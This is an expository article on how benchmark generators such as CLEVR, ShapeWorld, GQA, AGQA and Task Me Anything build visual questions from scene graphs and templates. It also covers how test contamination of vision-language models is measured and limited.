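# Generating benchmarks from templates and scene graphs to evaluate multimodal models

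## What a benchmark generator is, and what contamination means

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are fixed lists. A benchmark generator is a program that produces tasks on demand, each with its correct answer. Researchers have built generators for vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and answer in text, and for math and logic problems that need no picture.

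The usual task for a vision-language model is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model receives an image or a video and a question about it. An instance is one test item, consisting of the image or text, the question and the correct answer. A static benchmark is a fixed and usually published set of instances. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs and a scoring function that compares a model's answers with the expected ones. A generator keeps the scoring function but replaces the two sets with a procedure for producing instances, so users can make a test of any size, and no two users need to work with the same items.

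### A scene with two mugs

Suppose a photograph shows a red mug on a white plate and a blue mug beside the plate. A scene graph puts this into a form that a program can search. Objects with their attributes are the nodes, and relations between objects are the edges:

- mug 1: a mug, red
- mug 2: a mug, blue
- plate 1: a plate, white
- mug 1 → on → plate 1
- mug 2 → beside → plate 1

A template is a question with blanks, such as "What colour is the [object] [relation] the [object]?" With "mug", "on" and "plate" in the blanks it becomes "What colour is the mug on the plate?" The program finds the answer without touching the photograph, by working through the graph from the end of the sentence:

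1. Collect every plate. There is one, plate 1.
2. Follow the "on" edges that lead to plate 1 back to where they start. This gives mug 1.
3. Keep only the mugs. Mug 1 remains.
4. Check that exactly one object remains, and look up its colour: red.

The same steps give blue if "beside" replaces "on". *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), a generated VQA dataset of simple 3D shapes, calls such a chain of steps a functional program. It pairs each set of question templates with a program template that has the same blanks, so filling them in produces both the question and the program that answers it.

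The check in step 4 is needed to reject questions such as "What colour is the mug?", which has no single correct answer when the scene contains a red mug and a blue one. Johnson and colleagues call such questions ill-posed. They also reject degenerate questions, which include details that aren't needed to find the answer. If the blue mug were removed, "What colour is the mug on the plate?" would still have a correct answer, but a model could ignore "on the plate" and get it right. Its answer would not show whether it understands "on".

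Even in this tiny scene, two object words and two relations give eight ways to fill the template, but only two produce valid questions. Of the other six, four use "the mug" as a landmark when there are two mugs, and two ask about a plate on or beside the plate when no such plate exists.

All of this makes the answer correct relative to the graph, but the graph of a real photograph depends on its annotators. If the annotator overlooked the blue mug, the program would accept "What colour is the mug?", record "red" as the answer, and mark down a model that had detected both mugs. Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by generating a random scene graph first and then rendering an image from it, so the graph contains everything in the image.

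A generator's questions also depend on its designers, who choose the question types and vocabulary, write the templates, and set rules such as what counts as "beside". A program built this way is a hand-designed generator. If its scene graph doesn't record whether a mug is empty, it can produce a million questions about mugs but none about that.

### How test items reach the training data

Generators became attractive partly because fixed tests are prone to contamination, which is the presence of test instances, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues separate exact contamination, where the same item occurs in both places, from syntactic contamination, where the training data contain a version with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. Whether syntactic contamination should count is disputed, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the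 wording has changed, but Chen and colleagues count it. Contamination happens because researchers post benchmarks on the internet so that others can check their results, and developers train on as much of the internet as they can gather. Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders can seldom search it for test items.

A test with pictures can leak into training data in two ways, because a vision-language model typically begins as a language model trained on text alone and only later learns from images. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) defines unimodal contamination as the text of the question, with or without its answer, appearing in the text-only training data. Cross-modal contamination means that the image and the question appear together in the multimodal data. A web page that lists "What colour is the mug on the plate? Red" would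 be a unimodal leak even without the photograph.

Song and colleagues tested twelve models, nine open and three proprietary, on five benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffled the options so that the correct one changed position. For image captions, they blanked out keywords and had the model guess them, first in the original caption and then in a version translated into Chinese and back with Google Translate. A model that has memorised the published wording should do worse after these changes, while one that understands the image should do about equally well.

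Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on multiple-choice questions, falling from 70.3% to 65.0% on ScienceQA's training questions and from 67.3% to 64.9% on its test questions. Most other models' scores hardly changed on the test questions. On captions, GPT-4o lost 3.7 points on the COCO benchmark, and the open model idefics2-8b lost 5.1 on NoCaps. These drops are modest, and shuffling raised some scores by as much. Yi-VL-6B, for example, gained 5.2 points on the MMStar benchmark. Leakage cannot explain a gain, so changes of this size evidently have other causes too.

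Song and colleagues got firmer evidence from a control experiment, in which they added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on the test rose from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%, depending on when in training the questions appeared. Shuffling the answer options then lowered its accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points, but had not lowered the accuracy of the model trained without those questions.

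To test whether leakage can begin in the text-only stage of training, Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions, without the images, to the language models underlying several of the vision-language models. MMStar's creators had selected questions that need the image, and the prompt told the models to say when they did not know. LLaMA2-7B still answered 25.6% correctly, Qwen-7B 13.2% and Yi-6B 3.4%. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark's text had been in the training data. They may be right, but LLaMA2-7B's score is also close to what random guessing among four options would yield, although they checked that the prompt suppressed lucky guesses.

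*MIRAGE* (2026) tested a range of frontier models and benchmarks, and in every pairing the accuracy without any image was larger than the accuracy the image added. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these blind answers to language priors, which are expectations a model has learned from text in general. For example, a model asked for the colour of a plate it can't see may answer "white" because plates often are, even if the question was not in its training data.

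### Newer measurements

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) show how much leakage can inflate a score. They trained models on the test itself, and after three passes over MMStar, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 62% to 99%. They then had an image generator redraw the pictures so that a different option became correct while the rest of the scene stayed the same. On these altered items, which were somewhat easier, the clean model scored 78% and the contaminated one 56%. Park and colleagues also tested earlier detection methods, including option shuffling, on their contaminated models and found them unreliable. This weakens the case for using Song and colleagues' figures to judge individual models, but not the case that leakage happens.

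Deliberately training on a whole test is the extreme case of contamination, but ordinary training data also contains benchmark images. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) compared the images in three widely used open training sets with those in 66 public benchmarks, and found that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the training images also appear in the benchmarks. Models retrained without those images scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower on average. Some of that drop may come from losing useful training material, since a matching image does not prove that the test question leaked with it. Other pairs of training sets and benchmarks overlap far more. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) found overlaps of up to 84% of a benchmark's images by its similarity measure.

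However, a search for copied images can also flag images that are only similar. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for near-copies of test images. For SLAKE, a benchmark of medical scans, one image-comparison model flagged 19.8% of the test images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. When the researchers inspected the 20 most strictly flagged images, they found that the matches were the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. They also tried three methods that test for contamination using the probabilities a model assigns to a benchmark's text. Their control was BLIP-2, an older model that almost certainly had not trained on medical questions, yet two of the methods indicated contamination for it as well. The third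 method checks whether a model finds a benchmark more probable in its published order than in shuffled orders. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, it indicated contamination for all five of the newer models but not for BLIP-2.

Developers can search their own training data and so check directly some of what outsiders have to infer. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in the model's system card in April 2026. It had removed training images that matched test images, but most of the question-and-answer texts of CharXiv, a benchmark on scientific charts, were still in the data. Images and text can therefore contaminate training data separately. To estimate the effect on scores, Anthropic's staff rewrote 100 items by hand so that the answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest series in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos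 Preview and two competitors scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little. Anthropic also found a large fraction of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. Few of those questions were suitable for rewriting, and it omitted the results.

### Three ways to keep a test fresh

Anthropic's rewritten charts are a small example of dynamic evaluation, or testing on instances that are newly generated or altered for each evaluation. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three kinds, which carry different risks.

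**Generating from scratch.** The program creates a new scene, perhaps a green bowl beside a yellow jug, renders it and fills the template again. No earlier copy of the instance has to exist. However, the new scenes may differ from the material people care about, and Liu and colleagues expect this gap to widen as the content becomes more complex.

**Altering existing instances** means having a person or a model repaint the mug in the published photograph or reword the question. This avoids having to find or build new scenes. But the edit may change the question's meaning, and Liu and colleagues warn that scores then become harder to compare with those on the original benchmark. Much of the original item also remains, so a model that saw it in training could still recognise it.

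MMBench-Live's pipeline gathers recently uploaded images, with keyword searches limited to the past year, and has AI models write and check questions about them. One update of the older benchmark MMBench produced 5,900 instances in an hour or two for about $30. A manual check found 96.06% of the answers correct. A template program working from a complete scene graph does not have this error rate of about 4%.

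Recent material can still be contaminated. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 901 claims that fact-checkers reviewed in the last three months of 2025, after the known training cut-offs of the models tested. Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims were still potentially contaminated, because facts that were public before the cut-off were enough to settle them. The paper defines contamination broadly, counting a claim as contaminated if the model already holds the evidence that the human fact-checkers relied on, whether or not it has seen the claim.

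### Seeing the test and practising for it

A model can also gain an advantage from training on the generator, which means training on other output of the program that makes the test. This teaches the model the test's format and distribution, even if its training data contains no test instances. Suppose a developer ran the mug program ten thousand times and trained a model on the output, which included none of the test photographs. Memorised answers would not help the model, but it would have learnt that the answer is always a colour and that only two relations ever occur, and it would have had ample practice at finding one object by its relation to another.

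Johnson and colleagues generated CLEVR's 70,000 training images and 15,000 test images with the same program, and they intended models to train on one set and be tested on the other. Elsewhere, training and test data overlap less openly. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports overlap in both images and question types for MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics. At least 6.6% of MathVista's questions use images from the training sets of common academic datasets, and 2.2% match both an image and a question there. At least 6.1% are variations of a question about the age gap between two people in a picture, which is also common in a dataset called KVQA. A model trained on KVQA would have an advantage on those questions even if every face were new. *LMMs-Eval* (2024), an audit of more than 20 benchmarks, also lists recurring question structures as a form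 of contamination, along with duplicate and similar images.

It seems better to distinguish memorising a published test from practising on the template behind it, because fresh instances affect them differently. A memorised "red" is useless for a new photograph, but a model that has practised on the same template keeps its advantage. Its high score may be good evidence of skill at questions about mugs on plates and little evidence of anything else. How much can be inferred from the score then depends on how much the designers put into the program. Any generator therefore raises two questions: how far its handwritten question types, vocabulary and rules limit what it can test, and how much protection its fresh instances give when a model may have trained on the published test or on the program's output.

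## CLEVR and GQA: questions generated from scene graphs

Many early VQA datasets paired pictures with questions that people had written, and models could often answer these without understanding the picture. For example, "snow" was a good answer to "What covers the ground?" because people tended to ask about the ground when snow covered it. Johnson and colleagues compared such models with Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him, and they named CLEVR after him. They wanted a test that had few such cues and let them work out from a model's wrong answers which kind of reasoning had failed.

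### How CLEVR makes an instance

CLEVR's scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. An object can be left or right of another, in front of it or behind it. The everyday meaning of these words shifts with viewpoint and context, so Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically. One object counts as "behind" another if it lies further along the ground in the direction the camera points. Questions can also depend on whether two objects share a size, colour, material or shape.

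The generator works as follows:

1. It samples a scene graph of three to ten objects with random attributes and positions. Objects may not overlap, each must be at least partly visible, and no two may be so nearly level in the image that "left" or "behind" would be doubtful.
2. It renders the scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with small random changes to the lights and camera.
3. It picks one of 90 question families. Each family has one program template and about four wordings. The researchers wrote one or two of the wordings themselves, and crowd workers rephrased them.
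4. It fills the blanks, of which there can be up to 19. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search abandons a branch as soon as the scene rules it out. If the scene has no spheres, for example, it skips every question about something to the right of the sphere. The generator also rejects ill-posed and degenerate questions.
5. It runs the completed program on the scene graph and stores the result as the correct answer.

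The generator also discards some questions so that, within each family, the possible answers come up about equally often. Otherwise a model could do well by learning which answer usually goes with which wording.

One of Johnson and colleagues' example scenes has a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What colour is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program has seven functions, each of which works on the result of the one before:

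| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | small cube, cylinder, large cube |
| filter shape: cylinder | a set containing only the cylinder |
| unique | the cylinder |
| relate: behind | a set containing only the large cube |
| filter shape: cube | the same set |
| unique | the large cube |
| query colour | brown |

The "unique" function raises an error unless the set contains exactly one object, which is how the generator catches ill-posed questions.

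Both cubes in this scene are brown, so a model could ignore "behind the cylinder" and still be right. This makes the question easier than its program suggests, though it isn't degenerate, because those words are needed to identify the cube. Johnson and colleagues measured this effect by finding the shortest version of each program that still gave the same answer. For this question, that version has four functions and amounts to "What colour is the cube?" On questions about attributes, the models' accuracy seemed unrelated to the length of the full program but fell as the shortened program got longer. The number of steps in a generated question is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty unless someone also checks the scene for shortcuts.

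A model could also sometimes find "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the image, without locating the sphere. On attribute questions where this shortcut failed, the best model did significantly worse.

### What CLEVR found, and how quickly models caught up

CLEVR has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. The training set also contains 17,335 of the test questions, but with different images, so the answers may differ. Johnson and colleagues gave 5,500 test questions to crowd workers and took the majority answer of three workers for each question. Human accuracy was 92.6%, which *AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021), a later video benchmark, cites.

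The models that Johnson and colleagues tested date from 2016 or earlier, so their scores are now history. The researchers trained each one on CLEVR and included two baselines that never saw the images, to measure how much a model could guess from the question. Because every question came with a program, they could sort the results by the kind of reasoning involved:

- **Looking up an attribute.** The best model, which could focus on parts of the image, got 93% on questions with one spatial relation. It got 78% when the question involved finding an object that shared an attribute with another.
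- **Comparing attributes.** Asked whether two objects had the same size, colour, material or shape, every model scored about 50%, no better than a coin toss.
- **Counting.** The best model got 52%, and one that read only the question got 42%.

The question-only model also scored 60% on questions about whether an object existed, although "yes" and "no" were equally common answers. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the length of the question was a clue to the answer. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so a longer description makes "no" a better guess. They had balanced the answers within each question family, but descriptions within a family can differ in length.

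CLEVR also includes a test of whether models can cope with new combinations of familiar attributes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, calls it CoGenT, for Compositional Generalization Test. In the training images, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. In the test images, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any colour in both sets. The best model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% on the old combinations to 51% on the new ones, while its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90% to 81%.

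The models had evidently learnt which colours cubes come in, instead of learning colour and shape separately. They did well on new images with the old palettes, and failed only when the researchers changed the rule that produced the scenes. A fresh test generated with the same settings as the training data can therefore miss a serious weakness.

By early 2018, just over a year after CLEVR appeared, specialised models had come close to perfect scores on the main test, including MAC, a network that works through a question in several steps. Johnson and colleagues had warned against reading too much into such results, because a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world might also do well yet be useless in real settings. Even for CLEVR's own images, questions that people write freely often use words outside the generator's vocabulary and often require skills that a model trained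 on the generated questions lacks.

### ShapeWorld

Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) had much the same aim in *SHAPEWORLD*, but they put new combinations into every test. Their generator draws flat coloured shapes on a small image and writes a caption, and the model must decide whether the caption is true. Eight shapes and seven colours give 56 combinations. In the simplest dataset, 50 appear in training, three are used to tune the model, and the other three (a yellow rectangle, a cyan ellipse and a magenta cross) appear only in the test. Another dataset also varies the number of objects, with up to five in training and six in the test.

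ShapeWorld generates captions with a general computer grammar of English, so it can join simple statements into longer ones, such as "Most squares are green and there are some circles which are blue." It checks the first statement by testing whether more than half of the squares are green. To make a false caption, it either changes a true caption or pairs one with a different scene, then checks that the result isn't true by accident.

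Kuhnle and Copestake describe a ShapeWorld dataset as a process for generating data, with one set of constraints for training and another for testing. The separate constraints protect better against training on the generator than new images alone would, but only where the experimenter holds something out. A developer who generated training data with the test settings would remove that protection.

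### GQA: the same method with photographs

In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) objected that CLEVR has so few kinds of object that a model can memorise all the combinations. They kept the functional programs but used 113,018 photographs. Most of the scene graphs came from *Visual Genome* (2016), a dataset in which crowd workers had described the objects in photographs, their attributes and the relations between them. Hudson and Manning had crowd workers make another 5,000 graphs for the test set.

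The workers had described the images in their own words, so the graphs needed cleaning first. Hudson and Manning corrected typos, merged synonyms and removed rare or vague terms. This left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They then used word statistics, rules and manual checks to delete edges that would sound odd in a question, such as "woman in shirt" or "hand hugging bear". They also added information, such as which of two objects is further left, whether they share a colour, and the weather, if the objects in the scene make it clear.

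The question generator has 524 patterns. The researchers wrote 250 by hand and derived the other 274 from human-written questions in an older dataset, VQA. "What color is the apple?" became a pattern with blanks for the type of attribute and the object. A blank can also take a whole phrase, such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", so a short pattern can produce a long question.

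Many questions also need a plausible wrong alternative. If a girl is eating cake, the generator might ask whether she is eating ice cream. It chooses alternatives that would fit the scene but uses hand-made lists to avoid any that are too close to the truth, such as pink for something orange. It also avoids questions such as "What is on the table?", since several answers could be right.

#### Balancing the answers

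CLEVR's designers could give objects random colours, but in photographs most tomatoes are red. A model can exploit this without looking. Hudson and Manning couldn't change the photographs, so they deleted questions. They grouped the questions by answer type, such as colour, and then by subject as well, such as the colour of apples. In each group, the program ranks the answers from most to least common. At each rank *i* it compares the combined share of the answers so far with the share of all the rest, and deletes questions from the common end until

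(c₁ + … + cᵢ) / (1 − (c₁ + … + cᵢ)) ≤ b

where cⱼ is the share of the *j*-th most common answer and *b* is a limit that the designers choose.

Suppose that, of 100 questions about the colour of apples, 70 have the answer "red", 20 "green" and 10 "yellow", and that *b* is 1.5. The program first deletes 25 of the "red" questions, leaving 45 against 30 others. It then repeats the step with red and green as one group, within limits that keep the ranking unchanged. Red remains the most common answer, as it is in life, but always guessing red is correct less often. This balancing, the removal of near-duplicates and some sampling by question type reduced GQA from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million.

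On the balanced version of GQA, a model that saw only the questions got 41% right overall, but 22.7% on open questions, which don't offer two options or ask for a yes or no. MAC, which had come close to a perfect score on CLEVR, was the best model tested and got 54%, compared with 89.3% for people.

#### Consistency

The programs also let Hudson and Manning work out which answers follow from others. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple, and there is a red fruit to the left of the plate. For each question the model answered correctly, their consistency metric computes the model's accuracy on all the questions whose answers follow from that one, then averages the results. People scored 98.4%, MAC 81.6% and the question-only model 68.7%. A lucky guess helps less on this metric than on accuracy, because the model also has to get the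 related questions right.

#### How far the questions reach

Hudson and Manning estimated that 52% of GQA's questions are compositional, compared with 3% in VQA 2.0, whose questions were written by people. They chose to focus on factual questions that a model can answer from the image alone. GQA leaves out some things people ask about, including why something is happening, what a sign says, and anything that requires outside knowledge.

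The GQA paper also reports how well training carries over between GQA and VQA. The MAC model scored 68.3% on VQA after training on VQA, and 52.1% after training only on GQA. On GQA, it scored 54% after training on GQA, and 39.8% after training on VQA. Training on generated questions therefore helped the model on VQA too, but a good part of its score depended on having trained on the same kind of question.

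### AGQA: from photographs to video

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues extended GQA's method to 9,600 videos, averaging about 30 seconds, that crowd workers had filmed in their homes. Their scene graphs come from Action Genome, which lists objects and the person's relations to them in selected frames. They added the start and end times of actions from the Charades dataset so that questions could be about the order and length of events. For "What did they carry before putting something on a table?", the program finds when the person put something on a table, searches the earlier part of the video for when they were carrying something, and looks up the object.

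Twenty-eight handwritten programs and 269 handwritten wordings generated 192 million questions. Balancing reduced these to 3.9 million. For example, among questions that began "What were they lying on", the answer was "bed" 64% of the time before balancing and 34% afterwards.

This was not enough. HCRN, one of the strongest video models of the time, scored 47.4% with the video and 47.0% without it. On questions about whether something happened or existed, the version without video scored 72%, even though half the answers were "yes" and half "no".

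*AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) explained this a year later. The first version had balanced all questions about holding a dish as one group. But a person who opens a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, and so is more likely to be holding a dish. The phrase "before opening the refrigerator" therefore made "yes" more likely to be correct. When the researchers balanced the questions separately for each such phrase, the score of the model without video fell from 72% to 50%.

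The new version has 2.27 million balanced questions. Access to the video improved HCRN's overall accuracy on them by about two points, while the other two models gained less or lost accuracy. With the video, none of the three scored above 50% on questions with two possible answers. Most of the apparent skill at these questions had come from the wording. Balancing also depends on hand design, because the program can only even out answers within the groups its designers define.

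AGQA also has a test like CoGenT. Its training questions leave out certain combinations, such as "before" with "standing up", but include each part in other questions. On the first version of AGQA, the best of three models scored 52% on two-option questions with the new combinations, and the other two scored about 43%.

### What human-made graphs cost

Graphs of photographs and videos can leave things out, unlike CLEVR's graphs, which exist before the images. Hudson and Manning acknowledge that Visual Genome's graphs may not cover everything in a photograph. They therefore ran object detectors over the photograph before generating a question that depends on an object being absent or being the only one of its kind. This should catch some omissions, but the correct answer then partly depends on another model, which can also make mistakes.

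Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the errors in AGQA. Annotators often recorded an object only if it mattered to one of the listed actions. If someone briefly touched a table, the graph may not include it, and the stored answer to "Did they touch a table?" is then "no". The same object could be labeled a blanket in some frames and clothes in others. Some repairs introduced new errors. For example, if a person was first recorded holding a dish partway through the video, the program added the action of picking it up, but some people had walked into view already holding the dish.

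Poor annotations also ruled out some types of question. AGQA doesn't ask how many times something happened, because some annotators recorded each mouthful as a separate act of eating while others recorded the whole meal as one. It doesn't ask where people are looking, because human checkers couldn't tell reliably. In about 30% of the videos, too few objects had spatial labels to support questions about position.

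Even accurate annotations can lead to contradictory answers. Suppose a person picks up a blanket, looks out of a window and holds the blanket until the video ends, and the question is "Did they hold a blanket before looking out of the window?" In the first version of AGQA, the answer was "yes" if the program treated holding as a relation within a frame, and "no" if it treated holding as an action that had to finish before the person looked out. AGQA 2.0 treats holding as a relation. It also corrects a program that searched forward through the video instead of backward.

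How many of the stored answers are wrong is hard to tell from human scores, partly because the researchers gave people different tasks:

| Benchmark | What people did | Agreement with stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | answered questions | 92.6% |
| GQA | answered questions | 89.3% |
| AGQA | judged whether a given answer was correct | 86.0% |
| AGQA | chose an answer from a list | 71.6% |

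CLEVR's answers come from complete graphs, so most of the 7.4% that people got wrong are presumably human mistakes on long and awkward questions. Some of GQA's 10.7% must be human mistakes too. For AGQA, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues take the 86% to mean that about 14% of the questions contain errors. But the checkers also accepted a fifth of the deliberately wrong answers they were shown. If they missed real errors at the same rate and never rejected a correct answer, about 17% of the questions would contain errors. People were less accurate when they had to choose an answer from a list, which the researchers attribute to the harder task and to stored answers that are correct but ambiguous.

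*Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose generator reuses the graphs behind both benchmarks on a larger scale, reports human performance of 70% to 84% on GQA and AGQA. That range is too low for GQA, where people got 89.3% overall and at least 87.4% on every question type, and for AGQA's main figure of 86%. It does include AGQA's result for choosing from a list and the 83.5% for open questions when people judged a given answer. The paper contrasts this range with results on its own tasks, where two annotators scored between 92% and 100% depending on the type of task. The lowest of those scores is less than three points above GQA's actual 89.3%.

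## Task Me Anything: benchmarks made to order

CLEVR, GQA and AGQA are fixed sets of questions, so a researcher who wants to know something else about a model has to build another set. In Task Me Anything, Zhang and colleagues made the generator their main product. A user starts with a question about vision-language models, such as which one is best at recognising shapes, and the system generates a test to answer it. CLEVR also asks about shapes, but only cubes, spheres and cylinders. The researchers intended Task Me Anything for developers who need a model for a particular application. General benchmarks are little help to these developers because one score covers many skills.

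### The library and the generators

Task Me Anything generates questions from a taxonomy of 365 kinds of object, 655 attributes, 335 relations and 14 spatial positions. To depict them, it uses 113,018 photographs with scene graphs from GQA, 9,848 videos with scene graphs from AGQA, and 1,996 3D models of objects.

The 3D models took a lot of manual work. The team started with about 47,000 models in 1,230 categories from Objaverse, a public collection, and picked out 1,996 in 337 categories that were well made and clearly matched their labels. They annotated each model's colour, material and shape, and rendered it from all around. They kept only the views in which a person could tell what the object was, since a question about, for instance, a knife seen from the end of its handle would be unfair.

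The photographs, videos and 3D models came from projects that used different vocabularies for their labels. A multiple-choice question about an apple has two correct answers if the options include both "apple" and "fruit", so Task Me Anything merges the labels into a hierarchy of 927 concepts, which lets the program avoid such pairs.

Each of the 28 generators is a Python program that handles one type of question for one source of images. The sources are:

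- **Sticker grids.** The program pastes pictures of 3D models into a grid of two by two or three by three. This is fast, but the objects share no lighting, shadows or depth.
- **Tabletop scenes.** Blender, the 3D program that also rendered CLEVR, places the models on a table and films them with a fixed camera. Objects now have distances and can partly hide each other. For videos, the program changes an object's position or angle from frame to frame, so that it moves or rotates.
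- **Photographs and real videos.** The program generates new questions from the existing graphs, but the images themselves are old.

Zhang and colleagues avoided AI image generators because a generated picture might not match its scene graph, which would make the stored answer wrong.

A generator works in two stages. It first writes a plan, which lists whatever determines the question and the answer, such as two apples, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. It then uses the plan to make an instance, which consists of an image, the question "How many apples are there in the image?", several options and the answer, 2. One plan can produce many instances because the background, the other objects and the wrong options can all vary. Each plan is a row in a table, and the program can list every possible plan without rendering any images. Users can then search the table for the plans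 that matter to them and generate instances from only those.

### From a query to an answer

One of the paper's examples is the query "Which open-source model is the best at recognizing attributes of rotating objects?" The system handles it as follows:

1. It finds the generator for attributes of rotating objects, which has 33,264 plans. Half of them ask about "the rotating object", and the other half also specify the direction of rotation. A user who cares only about shape can drop the plans for colour and material.
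2. For each plan it uses, it picks a suitable 3D model, sets it on the table with other objects, turns it a little in each frame and renders the video. It then fills in the template and adds plausible wrong options. If the rotating object is beige, the others might be red, pink and green.
3. Each model answers several instances of each plan. The share it gets right is its accuracy on that plan.
4. The system averages the accuracies over the plans and ranks the models.

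The paper's diagram of this query gives the answer as Video-LLaVA-7B, a small video model, but that seems to be only an illustration. On a random sample of 300 such instances, the best open model was LLaVA-NeXT-34B, with 62.7%, the same as GPT-4o. The proprietary Qwen-VL-Max got 67.3%, and people got 100%. Video-LLaVA-7B led the seven small video models with a short prompt (49.3%) but not with a longer one (25.0%). The answer to even a simple query can therefore depend on which models the user includes and on the wording of the prompt.

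### Answering on a budget

Some queries need far more tests than this one. To find the ten counting tasks that a model does worst, a user would in principle have to test it on all of them. Zhang and colleagues support four types of detailed query:

- A top-K query asks for the K best or worst items, such as the ten colours a model most often gets wrong.
- A threshold query asks for everything above or below a given accuracy.
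- A comparison query asks where one model beats another by some margin.
- A debugging query asks where a model falls well below its own average, by one standard deviation.

The user sets a budget, which is the number of plans the system may test, and the system estimates the answer in one of three ways.

**Random sampling** tests a random selection of plans and answers the query from those results alone. This works poorly when the query is about extremes. The researchers' database of results has 17,238 plans for counting objects in sticker grids. A budget of 2,000 covers 12% of them, so on average the sample contains only about one of the ten worst.

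**Fitting** starts with the same sample but also predicts the results for the other plans. It describes each plan, with its question and answer, in a short text that a language model turns into a list of numbers. Similar plans get similar numbers. A Gaussian process then estimates the accuracy on an untested plan from the accuracies on tested ones, giving more weight to those that resemble it. If a model often miscounts forks and spoons, its predicted accuracy at counting knives will be low too. The system uses both the measured and predicted accuracies to answer the query.

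**Active learning** divides the budget into rounds. It fits the Gaussian process to a small initial sample, uses the predictions to choose which plans to test next, and refits with the new results. For a top-K query, it tests the plans predicted to be in the top K. For a threshold query, it tests those whose predicted accuracy is closest to the threshold, since they are the most likely to be misclassified.

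To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they generated over a million instances, 15 for each plan, and ran six image models and seven video models on them. This gave 24 million results. They then posed 1,137 queries, each with a budget of 2,000 plans.

| Method | Top-K: mean rank | Top-K: hit rate | Threshold: F1 | Comparison: F1 | Debugging: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
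| Random | 46.81 | 42.3% | 44.1% | 37.3% | 35.0% |
| Fitting | 34.43 | 46.8% | 46.5% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Active | 10.79 | 70.6% | 46.6% | 61.9% | 56.4% |

Mean rank is the average true position of the items that the method returns, so lower is better. For a top-ten query, a perfect answer scores 5.5. The hit rate is the share of returned items that belong in the top K. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the method finds.

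Active learning is clearly the best method for top-K queries, and it also helps with comparison and debugging. For threshold queries it is hardly better than a random sample. Its advantage also depends on the number of plans. The database has only 2,464 plans for some types of video question, so a budget of 2,000 covers most of them. In a separate test of one model, Qwen-VL-Chat, on the 17,238 counting plans, active learning had a mean rank of 32.2 and found two of the ten items. A budget of 3,000 improved the mean rank to 21.4, but it still found only two. In large sets, then, active learning tends to return items that are close to the most extreme but not the most extreme themselves.

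This is still useful for finding hard questions. In the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues used the active method to search for the plans on which popular open models did worst, with a budget of 300 tests per model for each question type. They collected 12,270 image questions and 3,567 video questions, on which the models' scores were 10% to 30% lower than on random ones. The models used in the search were bound to score somewhat lower, because the method chose questions they had got wrong, sometimes by bad luck. But GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, also did significantly worse, which is better evidence that the questions are hard. The researchers released the questions as a benchmark called Task-Me-Anything-2024. Because the list is fixed and published, it is as open to contamination as any other static benchmark, though the search can be run again on newer models.

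### What the 2024 models got wrong

For a general overview, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random plans from each generator and made three instances from each plan. They tested 18 models on the resulting 8,400 instances, with both a short prompt and a more detailed one. The table gives each model's better score. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores no longer describe the state of the art.

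| Source | People | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker grids | 99.4% | 62.8% (LLaVA-NeXT-34B) | 54.8% |
| Tabletop images | 99.7% | 61.1% (InternVL-Chat-1.5) | 58.6% |
| Photographs | 97.3% | 89.3% (Qwen-VL-Max) | 77.3% |
| Tabletop videos | 98.3% | 41.7% (GPT-4o) | 41.7% |
| Real videos | 99.3% | 69.6% (GPT-4o) | 69.6% |

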